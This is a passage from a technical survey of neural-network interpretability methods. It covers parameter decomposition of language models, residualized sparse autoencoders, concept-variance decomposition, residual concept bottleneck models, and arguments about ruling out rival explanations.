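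Ayonrinde and colleagues applied description length to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024. An SAE describes an activation by naming the active latents and giving their strengths. Naming one of 65,536 latents takes 16 bits, and naming one of a million takes about 20. A larger dictionary therefore adds bits that a count of active latents leaves out, even before including the bits for the dictionary itself. If every activation had its own latent, the count would be as low as possible but the description would be enormous. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) cites this work among the reasons to doubt that sparsity remains a good proxy for interpretability when pushed to the limit.

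### Dividing up the weights

Braun and colleagues use description length to divide a network's weights instead of its activations. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for components that add up to it. They expect a network to use only a few of these components on any one input. The component that stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, might include weights in several layers, but removing it should not change the network's output on a prompt about something else.

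Even when a decomposition contains all of a layer's weights, a residual can return if the analyst describes an input with only some of the components. Suppose a layer doubles the first number in its input and reverses the sign of the second. One component can do the doubling and another the reversal, and together they equal the layer's weights exactly. For the input (3, 0), the first component alone gives the correct output, (6, 0). For (3, 0.1), it still gives (6, 0), but the correct output is (6, −0.1), which leaves a residual of (0, −0.1).

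APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output for a given input. It keeps the k components with the highest estimates, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them so that the result matches the original output. One further training term makes the components add up to the original weights, and another penalises components that span more layers or dimensions than necessary.

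Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One stored features in superposition, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its functions across layers. APD recovered the mechanisms in all three with a small error. But each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. The method also works only when its settings, including k, fall within a narrow range, and an analyst usually can't know k in advance.

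Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced both problems. They divide each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, each of which reads the activation along one direction and writes to another. They also replace the fixed k with a learned estimate of each subcomponent's importance, g, between 0 and 1. During training, they multiply each subcomponent by

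m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training rewards low importance but also requires the output to stay the same, so a subcomponent should get a low value only if the network can do without it.

This method recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones that APD could hardly decompose. But when a mechanism spans several layers, someone still has to group its subcomponents afterwards. This was easy in the toy networks because the researchers already knew the mechanisms.

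### From toy networks to language models

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all its weight matrices except those that convert tokens to and from activations. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were important for any one token.

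These subcomponents don't add up exactly to the original weights, so the researchers put the difference for each matrix into an extra component, which makes the total exact by definition. They also fix the importance of the extra components at zero, which assumes that the network works without them. The assumption holds fairly well, since leaving them out raises the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. Describing each token with just a few subcomponents raises the loss much more. The last column below shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

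| What the researchers keep | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the extra components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important subcomponents, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When Gao and colleagues' SAE replaced GPT-4's activations, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. This is a similar fraction, but the SAE replaced activations at only one layer. The comparison is loose because the models differ greatly in size and possibly in training efficiency.

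A useless decomposition could also have a low loss. A lookup table with a separate component for every training example, each giving the right output for that example alone, would reproduce the model perfectly on the training data. To exclude such solutions, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same under any combination of changes to the unimportant subcomponents. This requirement also identifies pairs of subcomponents that cancel each other out. If one adds 5 to a score and the other subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the score, so both count as important.

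The new method searches for the most damaging combination during training, much as pessimal ablation looks for the most damaging values. But a search can miss the worst case, so it doesn't guarantee a bound. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can change the output drastically.

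Bushnaq and colleagues want to reduce this damage but don't think it should be zero. Someone who searches hard enough can combine many small interferences from parts of the network that an input barely uses. Preventing this would require keeping all those parts, which would make the description far longer. They suggest requiring robustness to the changes an analyst would realistically make, but acknowledge they have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness is enough.

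One of their examples shows how much a short description can miss. For the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket. A graph of 14 subcomponents gives the same prediction when the researchers remove all the others, but fails completely when they weaken the others in the most damaging way they can find. The model also predicts a closing bracket after "< u", though less confidently. For that prediction, a graph built to withstand such a search needed 162 subcomponents.

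Parameter decomposition assumes less about the form of the computation than a transcoder does, because any combination of components is a possible setting of the original network's weights. It still assumes that mechanisms add together and that each input needs only a few of them. Its rank-one pieces and its penalty on frequent use are only proxies for simplicity, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no reason to think these are the best choice.

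*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies the approach to the largest models to date. It decomposes one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B and, in a separate analysis, all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small. The method learns a sparse code for the activations and uses it to determine which weight components are active. It trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output instead of relying on changes in the model's final predictions.

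Cao and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of the components by giving a language model four texts on which one component was active and a fifth from another component, then asking it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Their components scored 68% on GPT-2, 62% on Gemma and 57% on Qwen, compared with 37%, 20% and 22% for the method of Bushnaq's team. Cao's team ran this comparison itself, on single matrices in models much larger than the one the older method was designed for. A transcoder treated as a weight decomposition scored 60% on Qwen, so the new method had no clear advantage over it there.

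This method scales better, but its sparse code brings back the kind of assumptions an SAE makes, and its training objective no longer requires the components to add up to the original weights. A component may therefore be easy to interpret even if the components together leave out part of the weight matrix.

### Removing what earlier layers predict

Another approach keeps SAEs but changes what they are trained to reconstruct. Much of a transformer's activation at one layer is information carried forward from earlier layers, so SAEs trained separately on each layer may learn the same features repeatedly. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) first fits a linear map with a constant offset from one selected layer to the next, then trains the later layer's SAE only on what this map fails to predict.

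Suppose a later activation contains a feature of strength 9, carried over from the earlier layer, and a new feature of strength 1. An ordinary SAE limited to one latent would encode the carried-over feature, because that reduces squared error far more. A residualized SAE (ReSAE) has only the new feature left to reconstruct. The reconstruction of the full activation is the linear map applied to the earlier layer's reconstruction, plus the output of the later SAE.

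One experiment replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B and varied the number of latents that each SAE could use from 40 to 320. ReSAEs explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. But when every SAE received activations from the unmodified model, ReSAEs preserved the model's loss better at every setting. With 320 latents, the loss with ReSAEs was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the original model.

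The result was more mixed when each SAE received activations that earlier replacements had already changed. Ordinary SAEs did better with the fewest latents, while ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320. In Gemma-2-9B, where the researchers tested only 160 latents, replacing the layers in sequence raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs, depending on how far apart the replaced layers were.

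This supports the earlier evidence that variance explained is a poor guide to what a network needs. The comparison is not quite equal, though, because a ReSAE reconstruction at a later layer also draws on latents from all the earlier selected layers, while an ordinary SAE uses only the latents from its own layer. ReSAEs also did worse on a test of removing a misleading cue without damaging useful information, so the best dictionary depends on its purpose.

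Poduval and colleagues still choose the layers, the linear map and the SAE design in advance. Anything that depends nonlinearly on the earlier layer is left for the SAE to capture, and whatever the SAE misses is still lost. They point out that a more flexible map could predict more, but might also remove structure an analyst would want to see.

### Publishing the unexplained share

Some methods instead report how much they leave unexplained. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check whether a network relies on shortcuts, such as a mark on a skin photograph rather than the lesion. The analyst supplies a list of concepts, and the method estimates how much of a layer's variance each one explains after accounting for the other concepts and the correct answer. It also reports the share that none of the concepts explains.

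The method first combines the concepts and the answer into uncorrelated components that account for variance in the layer. It then divides the variance of each component among the original concepts. If two concepts could explain the same variance, the method assigns it to the one that contributes more strongly. It therefore assigns little variance to a concept that merely correlates with something the network uses, but it may also assign little to a weaker concept that the network does use.

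In simulations with known answers, Rane and colleagues measured error on a scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (completely wrong). On the last hidden layer, their method's error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. On the single output number, a standard regression measure had slightly lower error than their method (0.14 versus 0.15).

They also trained classifiers on skin-cancer images after adding a microscope-lens artifact to some of the melanoma images. As the share of melanoma images with the artifact rose from 0% to 90%, the artifact's importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43% of the total for all listed concepts. For a classifier trained on images without the artifact, the method assigned it less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, even when the artifact was strongly correlated with melanoma in the test images. A linear probe assigned it up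 to 12%.

A large unexplained share suggests that the list of concepts may be inadequate, but doesn't show why. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that it could come from a missing concept or from a listed concept that the network encodes too nonlinearly for a linear method to detect. OthelloGPT illustrates the second case. If an analyst listed "black" and "white" as concepts, much of the board representation would look unexplained, although "mine" and "yours" would account for it. Because the share measures variance, even a small one could contain a feature that determines the answer.

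### Models with a residual channel

Researchers can also build a network so that its named concepts and its remainder are separate from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then uses only those to predict the species. Users can correct a mistaken concept and see how the prediction changes. But if the list of concepts is incomplete, the model lacks information it needs. Some designs therefore add a residual channel, a set of unnamed numbers that can carry the missing information.

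The channel can also undermine the concepts. If it carries enough information to identify the species by itself, correcting a concept may have little effect. If a user changes the wing colour while the channel still holds information that matches the old colour, the channel will conflict with the new value.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a joint Gaussian distribution to model the concepts and the residual numbers. When a user corrects a concept, the model also updates the other concepts and residual numbers that correlate with it. For example, if a concept score and a residual number each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.6, raising the concept score by 2 raises the expected residual number by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The training objective also penalises wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their correct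 values, which discourages the model from relying on the residual alone.

The researchers tested the design on images of birds and other animals, including versions with the concept lists cut from 112 to 22 and from 85 to 9. They report that it predicted better than competing models when concepts were missing, and that corrections remained effective. But for any one image, the update is linear in the corrections, so it can't represent a residual that depends on whether two corrected concepts agree, as the regression's residual did in the two-bit example. The analyst still chooses the concepts and the size of the channel, and nobody has named what the channel contains.

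Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, argue that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from how people design models. They report interpretable language models that perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. One of their conditions is that the output should not change if the concepts stay the same. An unrestricted residual channel would violate this condition. They define interpretability relative to a particular user, so the analyst has to specify that user's concepts and which combinations of them the user can follow.

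### Ruling out rival descriptions

Reducing or reporting the residual doesn't help an analyst choose between descriptions that all fit the data perfectly. Suppose the two inputs of the two-bit unit always agree in the analyst's data. The unit then outputs only 0 or 1, and "a", "b", "a AND b" and "a OR b" all predict its output without error. A single new input with a = 1 and b = 0 rules out all four, because the unit outputs 0.3. The formula 0.3a + 0.7b fits all of these inputs, but an input with a = 0 and b = 1 rules it out too, because the unit outputs 0.1 instead of 0.7.

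In *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term "equivalence class" for a set of descriptions that the available evidence can't distinguish. They argue that, in interpretability generally, a low training loss doesn't reduce this class to one description. For example, an analyst could mix an autoencoder's latents in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the decoder without changing the reconstruction. A sparsity penalty excludes many of these mixtures, but several sparse solutions can still score about equally well.

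More varied data can rule out more rival interpretations. If sentiment and topic always change together in the texts an analyst uses, no method can determine which of them a latent represents. Adding texts in which only one changes can separate the two. Joshi and colleagues cite a type of sparse autoencoder that applies this principle by learning from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under stated assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary separately.

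Interventions can provide variation that the data lack. A probe that predicts refusals from a model's activations shows only a correlation, since an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the refusal. If researchers change the activations and the model refuses more often, they have evidence that the activations affect refusals. To claim that a change would have caused a refusal on one particular prompt, they also need assumptions about what else would have stayed the same.

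Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. This is a pilot study, and the result depends on how the researchers interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which authors may use in weaker or stronger senses.

Interventions also have limits. If changing a component alters behaviour, that doesn't show that the component is necessary or that it is the only one with that effect. In OthelloGPT, edits based on the linear "mine" and "yours" directions worked only slightly better than edits based on the nonlinear probe for colour, so the interventions hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Sutter and colleagues showed that incompatible algorithms can pass the same intervention test if the analyst allows any map between activations and variables. Interventions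 therefore work best when the analyst has already restricted the rival descriptions and chosen a change for which they predict different results.

Some researchers think a unique description is unnecessary and interpretability should be judged by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there but fail elsewhere. They cite probes built on SAE latents that failed when the kind of data changed.

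The available tests also limit what an analyst can rule out. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up wouldn't reveal the difference, but a magnet would.
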